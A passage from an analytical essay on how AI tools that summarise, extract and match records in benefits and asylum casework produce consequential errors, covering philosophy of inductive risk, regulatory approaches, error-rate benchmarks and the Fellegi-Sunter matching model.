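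Suppose an asylum seeker mentions, without giving a date, that the police came to her brother's shop twice. A model instructed to list dated events in order would probably drop the remark, while one instructed to list every contact with the authorities would keep it. Every sentence in both summaries could be accurate. The better instruction depends on whether the office worries more about missing an inconsistent timeline or missing a threat, so inductive risk applies here too.

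The Home Office refused a freedom of information request for the instructions it gave the model. Outsiders therefore cannot check which details the department told the model to keep, though the refusal does not show that the instructions are biased. The department's other tool searches and summarises policy information about asylum seekers' home countries. It adds a further round of selection because the notes it draws on are already summaries.

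Open Rights Group also mentions that the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from its pilot because they were flawed. That is a reason to doubt the tool's accuracy, but the argument about selection applies equally to the other 91%, because they also left things out. Some of the group's claims go further than its evidence. For example, it says that people can easily adjust such tools to produce the results they prefer. That shows manipulation is possible, but not that anyone has done it.

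Officials' own notes are also selective, so this argument alone gives no reason to prefer them to software summaries. A poor instruction affects every interview the tool summarises, but an office can publish the instruction and invite criticism. It could hardly do the same with the note-taking habits of several hundred officials.

### Reporting probabilities instead of deciding

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists should therefore report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. In his example, a batch of polio vaccine may contain active virus, and a doctor who vaccinates children needs to be more certain the batch is safe than a vet who vaccinates pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe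 or unsafe will serve one of them badly, but both can use a probability.

Record matching seems well suited to this approach. A benefits office needs a stricter threshold to refuse payments than a researcher needs to estimate how many people claim in two districts, and software can report the same match score of 0.96 to both. The Ministry of Justice partly follows this approach by publishing its identifiers at three thresholds. It also seems right that the agency responsible for the consequences, rather than the vendor, should weigh them.

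Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.96 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.96, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these might be fatal to it. The philosopher Katie Steele considers the criticism of Rudner's argument justified, but in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

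Rudner's objection applies to record matching. The 0.96 probability depends on which fields the developers compared and what they assumed about errors. To save time, software often compares only records that share some feature, such as the year of birth, and treats all other pairs as non-matches. If a clerk mistyped the year in one record, the software never compares the two and produces no probability for anyone to weigh.

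A bigger problem is that caseworkers often do not see the probability. Ana's file recorded only that she received another supplement. Even if it had included the 0.96, her caseworker would still have needed a threshold, because her eligibility depends on whether she receives the money, not on how likely it is. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) similarly notes that a number between 0 and 1 is not much help in deciding whether two records match.

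It is also unclear how Jeffrey's approach would work for summaries. A model could attach a probability to each statement it includes, but the official would still not see the statements it left out. The model could list those too, but the list would be almost as long as the interview.

Jeffrey's reply shows that matching software can leave much of the value judgement to others, but it is not a defence of software that applies a threshold itself and passes on only the result.

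### Tasks with almost no room for judgement

Two files are byte-identical if they contain the same data in the same order. Software can check this with almost no risk of error, and the answer doesn't depend on how serious anyone thinks a mistake would be. Douglas accepts that such cases don't require a value judgement about errors, since there is little point in weighing the consequences of an error that almost never happens. Critics therefore exaggerate when they say that every preprocessing step depends on such a judgement.

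But an office often needs to know more than whether two files or pieces of text are identical. Two scans of the same payslip are not byte-identical, so an office that wants to find such duplicates needs a looser test and has to decide how similar two files must be to count as duplicates. Deleting even an exact duplicate can do harm. If two sisters share a flat and upload the same tenancy agreement with separate applications, deleting one copy could leave one of them without proof of her rent.

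Georgia's "exact match" law for voter registration shows that a rule without a probability threshold can also favour one kind of error. As *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* explains, the law required a voter's registration to match driver or Social Security records exactly. Records for "Ana" and "Anna" would fail that test even if they belonged to the same woman. A typing error or an outdated record could put a registration on hold, and one study found that the law could predominantly affect non-white voters. The state accepted many missed matches in order to avoid false ones.

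### Value judgements and high risk

The last reply, that a step can involve a value judgement without being dangerous, is correct. Someone has to decide whether an archive lists letters by date or by sender, and either choice suits some users better than others, but it would be absurd to impose the high-risk rules for that reason. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly concede that models often have to settle on one interpretation to be useful, and that this is a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they describe.

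The same threshold formula applies to a shop removing duplicates from its mailing list and an office checking asylum records, but a mistake by the shop costs about as much as a stamp. Whether either system needs strict regulation depends on how often it makes mistakes and what happens to people as a result, not on whether someone had to choose a threshold.

However, the reply does not show that matching is neutral. The European Commission forbids exempt software from judging the value of data. A match threshold arguably makes no such judgement, but it determined whether Ana's file contained a second supplement.

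Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. A benefits office could follow this advice by recording how many times worse it judged one error to be than the other when it set its threshold, and who approved it. Ana could hardly prove that a statistical model was wrong, but she could argue that wrongly refusing someone rent support is more than 19 times as bad as paying it twice.

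## The case for judging each step by its effect on decisions

Suppose, setting aside the false match, that two benefits offices use the same payslip reader, and in both it misreads Ana's May pay as €1,840. One office asks applicants to confirm their figures before it refuses anyone, so Ana corrects the mistake in a minute. The other sends her a refusal with no figures, and she never finds out what went wrong. The software does the same procedural task in both offices, and its developers made the same choices about thresholds and categories, but only the second office leaves her without the supplement.

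People who take the third view would judge how risky a step is by asking how often it gets decisive fields wrong, whose files contain the errors, and whether anyone catches them. They would also ask what the office does by default when nobody objects, and whether people get back what they lost. They conclude that neither the name of a task nor the presence of a value judgement is enough to settle how risky it is.

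### Rules that look at how an office uses the software

The clearest official version of this view comes from medicine. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from FDA, the US drug regulator, bases the risk of an AI model on the model's influence (how much its output counts compared with other evidence) and how bad a wrong decision would be. FDA adds that this is "not risk intrinsic to the model".

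In one FDA example, a model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes has a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the potential harm from a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume. A wrong volume could also do serious harm, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch as well, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium. FDA took the approach from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. A benefits office that compared payslips with tax records would reduce the influence of its payslip reader in much the same way.

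In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, applies similar reasoning to job applications. The memo advises federal agencies on which hiring tools count as "high-impact" and therefore need stricter risk management. "The inquiry is functional, not formal," Kupor writes. A tool that extracts and summarises an applicant's documents is generally not high-impact if an official reads the full application and justifies the decision from it, but it is high-impact if officials in practice approve its output without doing so, whatever the written procedure requires. The memo is meant to encourage agencies to use AI, and an agency that wants to avoid the stricter rules has a reason to overstate how carefully its officials read applications.

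Canada's rules depend on the role software plays in a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists summaries of client information and approximate data matching among the uses covered, even when an officer makes the final decision. The rules also cover software without AI, but not a check that an applicant has filled in all mandatory fields. The European Commission's draft would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits office, so Canada's rules could cover a tool that is exempt from the EU's strict rules. Canadian departments assess each system's impact, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* takes into account how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

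*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, also warns that selecting or categorising information can influence a decision even if the task is preparatory. Its example is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A wrong result could endanger the right to asylum if the software's users do not correct it. But the agency wants a narrow reading of the Article 6(3) exemption rather than leaving everything to case-by-case assessment, partly because providers assess themselves, and some of the people it interviewed disagreed about how to classify the same system.

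### A simple model

The questions about errors, detection, outcomes and repair fit into one formula:

lasting wrong outcomes = files × decisive-error rate × share nobody catches × share that changes the outcome × share nobody repairs

The decisive-error rate is the share of files in which the step gets a decisive field wrong or leaves it out. Staff catch some of these errors before the decision, and only some of the errors they miss change the outcome. Ana's true average was about €37 below the income limit, so a €200 misreading in one month was enough to disqualify her, but an applicant with an average of €900 would have qualified despite the same error.

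A hypothetical office handles 100,000 files a year. Its software makes an error that could change the decision in 2% of them, or 2,000 files. Staff miss 40% of these errors, or 800, and a quarter of those lead to wrong outcomes, or 200. If the office later corrects half of the wrong outcomes, 100 remain. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Wrong outcomes | Lasting wrong outcomes |
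|---|---:|---:|
| None | 200 | 100 |
| Software errs in 1% of files, not 2% | 100 | 50 |
| Staff miss 80% of errors, not 40% | 400 | 200 |
| 5% of missed errors change the outcome, not 25% | 40 | 20 |
| Office repairs 90% of wrong outcomes, not 50% | 200 | 20 |
| Office handles 1,000,000 files, not 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the number of lasting wrong outcomes. The office should therefore start with whichever is cheapest to improve, which may not be the software. For example, an office that checks existing recipients could keep paying them until it has confirmed a problem. If this cut the share of missed errors that change the outcome from 25% to 5%, it would prevent as many wrong outcomes as reducing the software's error rate from 2% to 0.4%.

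A more accurate tool may not reduce wrong outcomes if staff catch fewer of its errors. For example, if a tool makes 500 decisive errors and staff miss 40% of them, 200 cases end with the wrong outcome. A new tool that makes half as many errors would also lead to 200 wrong outcomes if those errors were so plausible that staff missed 80% of them. This is a reason to be careful about DWP's newer tool for coding illnesses, whose mistakes are probably rarer than the old tool's but harder to spot.

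The totals also need to be compared with the number of wrong outcomes without the software. If clerks typing in the same figures made decisive errors in 3% of files and their colleagues missed 30% of those, the invented office would have 225 wrong outcomes, so dropping the software would make things slightly worse. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives a real example of this trade-off. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal budgets, it accepted the risk of more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

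### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the right total only if the office measures each share among the cases that remain at that point. Multiplying separate averages can give the wrong total because errors cluster. Suppose half of the 100,000 files are typed and half handwritten. The software errs in 0.5% of the typed files and 3.5% of the handwritten ones, and staff miss 10% of the errors in typed files but 70% in handwritten ones. The averages are still 2% and 40%, and multiplying them gives 800 missed errors. In fact, staff miss 25 errors in typed files and 1,225 in handwritten ones, for a total of 1,250. If a quarter of them change the outcome, there are about 313 wrong outcomes instead of 200, and nearly all of them affect people who wrote by hand.

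Groups also differ in how easily they recover. If half of the 200 people with wrong outcomes have an adviser and get 90% of their cases repaired, while the other half have no help and get 10% repaired, the average is still 50%, as in the original example. But 90 of the 100 lasting errors then fall on people without help. In the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights, assessors consider which groups are more exposed to a harm and how much effort each would need to overcome it, along with how serious, widespread, probable and reversible the harm is.

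A wrong decision can do harm even if it is later corrected. If corrections take three months, the 100 people whose cases the office corrects go without a combined 300 months of support. Someone who loses a flat while waiting will probably not get it back, even though they will get the money. The Council of Europe similarly warns that delay can make harm less reversible. The formula also gives wrong payments and wrong refusals equal weight, so an office should at least count them separately.

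An assessor who tests each step separately can also mistake serious errors for harmless ones. In Ana's full file, the misread payslip and the false match were each enough for a refusal, so correcting only one would not have changed the outcome, and both could have seemed harmless. The office therefore has to test the whole process too, much as the European Commission wants to assess linked AI systems together.

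### Measuring effects before people get hurt

Critics can object that an office learns about these effects only after it has started using the software, when people have already lost money or suffered worse harm. A rule based on the type of task at least applies from the first day of use.

This is partly true, but an office can estimate most of the factors in advance. It can measure the error rate on old files with known answers. It can plant errors in closed cases and see how many its staff find, although they will probably look harder than usual if they know they are being tested. It can also rerun past decisions with the wrong figures and count how many outcomes change. Repair is the hardest to predict, because past appeals reveal only the errors that somebody discovered.

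The office can then run the software alongside its clerks for a while, basing decisions only on the clerks' entries, before moving to a pilot that affects real decisions. Canada's rules treat such a pilot as live use but don't cover tests on sample data. This seems right, since a wrongful refusal harms an applicant as much in a pilot as in the finished system. US federal rules from April 2025 require both kinds of evidence. According to National Law Review, agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it and assess its impact before and throughout its use.

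A small pilot limits the damage but also provides less evidence. At the rates in the invented case, 1,000 files would produce about two wrong outcomes, with a roughly 13% chance of none. Even if the office checked all 1,000 and found no wrong outcomes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 people in 100,000. Errors that affect only a small group are even easier to miss.

A pilot also tests only the process the office used at the time, so the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) advises the UK tax authority to reassess the risks if it cannot run a scheme as planned. The authority relaunched its travel-data checks on child benefit claims with a limit of 50 new cases a week. Staged release like this is a good answer to the objection when the office can undo its mistakes and is looking for them. For deportations, even one wrong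 outcome in a pilot may be irreversible, so staged release is a poor answer and the case for testing software without letting it affect decisions is much stronger.

Judging each step by its effect on decisions assumes that agencies will do the assessments. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 70 Dutch government organisations with 433 AI systems. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. The auditors also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. In slides on the audit, van Noordt (2024) quotes one organisation that had put "relatively simple AI" in the minimal-risk class and expected to reclassify some systems later. Simplicity is a bad guide to risk, because a very simple tool can misread someone's income. But the Dutch findings also weaken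 the case for letting agencies judge their own use of software, unless someone outside checks the numbers.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts, though no measurement can settle how many faster payments would justify one wrongful refusal.

Overall accuracy cannot confirm that errors in decisive fields are rare, as people who consider preprocessing low risk expect. A tool that reads 99% of all fields correctly might still get pay wrong in one file out of twenty. Critics also suspect that tests overlook omissions. A test that checked only the fields in the template would have given a perfect score to the system that ignored the letter from Ana's employer.

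The distribution of errors also matters. If repeated mistakes involve one employer's payslip layout, an office can fix them together. If they involve unusual documents or certain kinds of names, the same people may run into errors at one office after another.

The low-risk view also depends on caseworkers catching errors, but critics doubt they will when nothing looks wrong. The effect of the errors they miss depends on how many applicants are close enough to a legal limit for a wrong figure to change the result, and on whether the office stops a payment automatically or asks a question first.

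The last disagreement is about how often people harmed by a tool learn of the error, prove it, and get the office to correct both the record and the decision before the loss becomes permanent.

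## How often AI misreads, misfiles or omits information

The software misread one character on Ana Petrova's May payslip, recording her pay as €1,840 instead of €1,640. If the payslip has 1,000 characters and the office needs 20 fields from it, the software read 99.9% of the characters and 95% of the fields correctly, but failed on the document as a whole. An accuracy figure therefore depends on whether it counts characters, fields or whole documents.

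### Measures of accuracy

Researchers usually score text recognition by its character error rate. This is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Word error rate is the same measure for words. Both count all mistakes equally, so a wrong letter in the employer's address raises the error rate as much as a wrong digit in Ana's pay.

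Accuracy per field is closer to what an office needs, because a field usually counts as correct only if the whole value is right. Accuracy per document is stricter, since one wrong field spoils the document. If a form has n fields and the software gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole form right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per field and 40 fields, that is

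0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about 33% of forms contain an error. To bring this down to 1% of forms, the software would have to read 99.975% of fields correctly.

A blurred scan tends to spoil many fields at once, so errors are not fully independent. In 1,000 forms with 40 fields each, a 1% error rate means 400 wrong fields. These could all be in ten unreadable forms or spread across 400 forms, so between 1% and 40% of forms could contain an error.

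Assuming that errors are independent can still give a close estimate of how many forms a model will get entirely right. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 US government forms that a program had filled with invented, typed data. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 98.0% of fields right from an image of the form, but only 82.8% of forms entirely right. The median form had 11 fields, for which independent errors would give about 80%. The researchers, who work at IBM, estimate that mistakes in their answer key account for 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of the model's 2% error rate. But the forms had no checkboxes or handwriting, which made them easier to read than much of what applicants send in.

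Omissions and wrong values should be counted separately, because someone may ask about an empty field but a wrong value looks like a completed entry. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) separates them and reports that misread digits often produced plausible but wrong values.

Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, so it falls when software invents values. Recall is the share of true values that the software finds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on 750 images of cheques, shows why both matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 99% of the dates, but it returned 686 false dates and 304 true ones, so its precision was only 31%. GPT-4.1 had a perfect score for the name of the bank, which came from a very short list, but scored only 0.79 out of 1 for the date, so an average of the two would overstate how well it reads dates.

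### Garbled text and invented text

Older text recognition works mainly from the shapes of characters. Its errors often look like "€l,64O", which a person or a simple format check can spot, but it can also turn a 6 into an 8, which a format check would miss. Vision-language models generate text from both the image and learned language patterns. This helps them recover a smudged word from context, but they can also produce fluent text that is not on the page.

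*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The archive is mostly typewritten reports, and the pages were noisy black-and-white microfilm scans. The researchers ran 17 systems, one of them in two modes, and compared the results with correct transcriptions.

In its reasoning mode, Qwen 3.6, an open vision-language model, had the lowest median character error rate, at 1.7%, compared with 5.7% to 20.7% for the four traditional systems. But its mean was 11.2%, slightly worse than the 10.2% of DocTR, the best traditional system, because it failed badly on a few pages. Qwen still got far fewer words wrong on average, 15% compared with DocTR's 31%.

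Some failures were obvious. Models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves, often at long rows of dots, which are also common on forms. Other failures would be hard to notice without the original. Models added names to lists of people, and replaced people and countries with different ones, mostly where the text was clearly legible. The researchers' standard instructions were to mark unreadable passages and not to invent text, yet most of the models they show wrote plausible words for a patch with no readable text, and the words differed between models. Swapping one surname for another barely changes the character error rate. Gardella and colleagues give examples of such errors rather than counts, so it is unclear how common they are.

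Benefits offices rarely receive 50-year-old microfilm, so these error rates probably overstate the risk for a photographed payslip. Asylum files are somewhat more similar to the microfilm, since they may contain poor copies of police papers or lists of detainees. The kinds of error are more likely than the rates to apply to other documents, because many had nothing to do with damage to the page. To protect sensitive documents, the researchers tested only models they could run on their own computers. Stronger commercial models may do better, but an agency with the same privacy concerns might not be able to use them.

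Similar mistakes occur on clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows models altering a percentage in a business plan and copying a skill score from the neighbouring label. On a degraded copy of another page, a model kept the label "Registrar" but left out the filing statement and its date, which it had included when reading the clean copy.

### Forms, payslips and identity documents

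Payslips are among the easier documents to read. Han and colleagues' best set-up at OCBC got 96.9% of payslip fields right, compared with 84.0% for financial statements. The sample had only 39 payslips with five fields each, and six of the 195 fields were wrong. If pay is about as hard to read as the other fields, someone who submits three payslips, as Ana did, has a roughly 9% chance that at least one pay figure will be misread. Other combinations of tools got between 80% and 94% of payslip fields right. Newer models would probably do better, but the bank was testing its own system, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

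AI tools read some bank statement layouts less accurately than others. *AI-BAAM* (2025) reports an average score of 98.1% for transaction tables from six Malaysian banks, though this includes partial credit for near misses. Most tools read one bank's tidy tables almost perfectly, but another bank's multi-line descriptions lowered one tool's score for dates to 70.9%. An applicant's risk of an error could therefore depend on which bank they use.

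Results for identity documents range from nearly perfect to very poor. *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) reports a score of 0.999 out of 1 for a vision-language model reading names and numbers from synthetic Chinese identity cards. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the phone maker Xiaomi that used photos and app screenshots. Xiaomi's own model scored 84.2% on identity cards, while four other small models scored between 1% and 59%. Xiaomi built both the test and the top-scoring model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. But applicants do send photos and screenshots, so these lower scores are probably a better guide to accuracy in practice than the score for synthetic cards.

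Error rates also depend on the task. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested software on about 1,000 real mortgage documents at the Canadian bank BMO. The software's answers included something with no basis in the document 1–3% of the time when it only had to extract content, and 18–33% of the time, depending on the set-up, when it had to apply a rule with several logical steps. All the set-ups used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models are likely to make fewer errors. Still, copying a pay figure is much easier than working out which payments count as regular income, and an office that tests a tool only on the first task won't know whether it can do the second.

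A correct number can also end up in the wrong field. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) extracted physical measurements from scientific papers. Their checks stopped 402 of 816 values, yet 30 of the 112 accepted values they audited were defective. In an earlier run, nearly half of the false values were the right number under the wrong label or condition. Scientific tables are harder to read than payslips, but the same mistake is easy to make on a payslip that lists monthly pay next to pay for the year so far, and checking that the number appears on the page would not reveal it.

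The broadest recent comparison, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 systems on 370 documents in June and July 2026. LlamaExtract ranked first, but the researchers work for the company that sells it, so its scores need independent confirmation. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100.

| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Scanned | Handwritten |
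|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LlamaExtract, most accurate version | 96.6 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| LlamaExtract, cheapest version | 90.8 | 69.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 93.1 | 26.8 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 71.1 | 74.2 |

When the systems made errors on long documents, they mostly left out whole records rather than misreading them. In a benefits case, a bank statement could lose its last few months even though every remaining transaction was correct. On forms with many blanks, the systems typically erred by filling in fields that the applicant had left empty.

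The most accurate version of LlamaExtract cost 8.1 US cents a page and the cheapest cost 1.0 cents. An office that processes a million pages a year would save $71,000 by choosing the cheapest version, so the tools used on applicants' documents may be less accurate than those with the best published scores.

### How one fault spreads

California requires prosecutors to base their initial charging decision on a police report with certain references to race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a tool they developed to remove these references. It turns the report into text, then uses a language model first to find the narrative and then to remove the references.

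Many of the reports that the researchers collected to test the tool had black bars over names, which agencies had added before public release. The bars often kept the text recognition software from following a line of text, which caused further errors in later steps. The researchers therefore excluded such reports from their main sample. In the remaining reports, 3.3% of narratives still contained something that the law required the tool to remove.

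Excluding redacted pages was reasonable, since prosecutors receive the original reports. But other offices do get redacted pages, for example when a hospital has covered another patient's name. Those offices would need to test such pages separately.

Problems in early processing steps can substantially reduce the accuracy of later extraction. In tests at OCBC, accuracy across all documents fell from 87.3% to 75.2% when Han and colleagues replaced one OCR engine with another and kept the same extraction model. Leaving out image clean-up, without changing the OCR engine, lowered it to 71.0%. Poor text recognition can also make the system discard the page that holds the value it needs to extract.

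Filters can omit information even when every word is legible. The system that Bertaglia and colleagues built for consultation responses drops any PDF page with fewer than 30 words, and it still labels a document reliable if it has lost one or two pages. These rules make sense for long position papers, but a page from an employer confirming shorter working hours can easily have fewer than 30 words and would be dropped.

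### Misfiled documents

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor measure of document classification when the important category is rare. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 letters that DWP's software processes each day come from people who need urgent help. A tool that labelled every letter non-urgent would be 99% accurate but would find none of the urgent letters, giving it a recall of zero.

Walia and colleagues used a GPT-5.5 classifier to find police reports with black bars or other existing redactions. In a small sample labelled by hand, it found 92.5% of the redacted reports, but about 35% of the reports it flagged had no redactions. These false alarms did little harm because they only made the research sample smaller. If DWP's tool missed the same share, it would miss about 19 of the 250 urgent letters every day. Recognising distress is a different task from spotting a black bar, so the real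 figure could be much better or worse.

Readers can easily mistake other published figures for accuracy rates. The classifier that Fehlis and colleagues describe accepts its own label for about 96% of pages, but that figure measures how often it is confident, which may differ from how often it is right.

### Scripts, languages and accents

Text recognition works much better for some writing systems than for others. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.5% on Latin script, 79.0% on Cyrillic, 36.8% on Arabic and 7.0% on Tamil. Its Tamil output was always in Tamil script, so a caseworker who cannot read the language would have no obvious sign that the text was wrong. Another small model, LightOnOCR-2, scored 29% on Tamil but only 26% on Chinese characters, where Qwen scored 78%. Larger models may narrow these gaps, but an office should test a tool on the scripts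 its applicants use.

AI can also misread words in one language as words in another that uses the same script. Gardella and colleagues report that, on the Uruguayan pages, the vision-language model Surya often read unclear Spanish words as English ones.

Comparisons by language can mislead if the types of document also differ. OCBC's best set-up got 92.8% of fields right in non-English documents, above its overall average of 87.3%. But more than half of the non-English documents were payslips, compared with 10 of the 68 English ones, and payslips are easier to read. The result is poor evidence that the tool reads Chinese or Indonesian better than English.

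Walia and colleagues cite a 2020 audit that found large disparities for Black speakers in commercial speech recognition systems. They add that later work suggests the audit helped push vendors to pay more attention to Black speech patterns. The 2020 findings may therefore be out of date, but an agency that transcribes interviews still has good reason to measure errors by accent. Translation can also change meaning, and there seem to be no public error rates by language for machine translation of case files.

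### Automatic checks

The confidence that vision-language models state is a poor guide to which readings an office needs to check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave a correct value higher confidence than a wrong one only 55–74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model five times and comparing the answers did not work better, because the model often gave the same wrong answer each time.

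The researchers, also at OCBC, then combined several signals, including image quality, the value's position on the page and agreement with a second model. This raised the figure to 91% or more. The software could approve 49–72% of fields automatically, with errors in at most 10% of them. A benefits office would need a much lower error limit for fields that decide a claim, so its staff would have more fields to check.

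Agreement between tools is a useful but imperfect sign that a field was extracted correctly. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*, fields were correct in 98.7% of cases when four combinations of tools agreed on them. But the two text recognition models shared 71% of the errors that occurred with language-model extraction, so a second tool often fails on the same field.

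Invented quotes are easier to detect than omissions, because software can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. Bertaglia and colleagues searched the original submissions for their system's quotes and found 99.1% of them. That figure is little evidence of how often the system left out passages it should have quoted.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find omissions in clinical notes. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. A model then read the consultation transcript and scored the notes. Across eight designs, it gave the flawed note a lower score in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with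 an omission, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

According to the researchers, omissions are harder to catch because they leave no text to check. The checker can search the transcript for a drug that the note mentions but nobody prescribed, but if the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in the note shows that it is missing. Rewording the instructions or combining votes from several checkers did not solve this problem.

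The software did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had one, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, it would find about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 56 complete ones.

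Offices could use this method for medical reports and asylum interviews, but they would have to decide which facts matter. When two models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more than by chance. Agreement was much higher in tests with written criteria. Human notes are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

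### Documents without public error rates

Most of the figures come from banks, software companies and academic collections. There seem to be no public error rates from live casework for employers' letters, tenancy agreements, foreign birth certificates, handwritten letters to benefits offices, or summaries of medical reports in disability claims. For asylum interviews, the main public figure is the 9% of summaries that the UK Home Office removed from its pilot. That figure does not show how many of the remaining summaries lacked an important fact.

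Error reports from users are not a reliable measure of how often software makes mistakes, because users can only report the errors they notice. California prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed, compared with the 3.3% that Walia and colleagues found in their own sample. That sample favoured long reports with many names, which may explain part of the difference. To learn its own error rate, an office would have to compare the software's output with the original documents in a random sample of cases, including those nobody has complained about.

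## How record matching confuses people with one another

There may be no document that shows whether two database records belong to the same person, so a wrong match can be harder to check than a misread pay figure, which an office can compare with the payslip. The Ministry of Justice had people label pairs of records by hand to test Splink, its statistical matching tool. The labels varied depending on who did the labelling, so the ministry treats them only as a rough guide. It still uses Splink's matches in live cases, including a pilot in Essex where the tool finds the police numbers of people on probation and the ministry sends these to the police every day to identify any arrests. A false match could lead a probation office to believe that someone on probation had been arrested when the police had arrested someone else.

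### From two records to one person

The software first puts the records into a common format. The ministry's system converts text to capitals, makes punctuation consistent, removes invalid postcodes and writes every birth date in the same order. This removes meaningless differences, but it can also create errors. Allen and Hatfield (2025) warn in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that a rule expanding "St." to "Street" will garble an address on a road named after a saint.

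Comparing every record with every other in a large database would take too long. A database of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 records form about 5 billion. Dedupe's *Making Smart Comparisons*, a guide to another matching tool, calculates that comparing them all would take six days at 10,000 comparisons a second. Ten times as many records form about a hundred times as many pairs, and the ministry's older magistrates' court database has 19.6 million records. Developers therefore use blocking, which limits comparisons to records that share some feature, such as a birth year or the first letters of a surname.

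Larger databases also produce more errors. If software without blocking wrongly linked one pair in a million, 100,000 records would produce about 5,000 false links. Suppose the database also contains 5,000 pairs that do match, and the software finds them all. Half of its links would then be wrong, even though it classified 99.9999% of pairs correctly. Blocking prevents only some of these errors, because most of the pairs it discards are records that clearly belong to different people. The records of two women called Petrova with the same birth date would probably stay in the same block, where the software could still link them.

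The software scores each remaining pair, links those above a threshold and groups the linked records into clusters, each meant to represent one person. Grouping can spread a mistake. If Ana Petrova has three records and Anna Petrova has four, one false link may put all seven in the same cluster, even though most of them would never have matched directly. Ministry staff who find an error can record a manual override to stop it from recurring.

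### How the software weighs the evidence

Splink's statistical model follows the Fellegi-Sunter method, which dates from 1969. For each field, m is the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the chance that they agree if they belong to different people. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. If the field agrees, the model adds a weight of

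log₂(m/u)

and if it disagrees, the model adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose two records of the same person agree on surname with probability m = 0.95. If two strangers share a particular surname with probability u = 0.001, agreement on it adds log₂(950), or about 9.9, to the match score. A more common surname is weaker evidence because more strangers share it. With u = 0.01, agreement adds only log₂(95), or about 6.6.

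The model also needs a starting point, which is the chance λ that a random pair matches, expressed as log₂(λ/(1 − λ)). It adds up all the weights and converts the total M into a probability:

2^M / (1 + 2^M)

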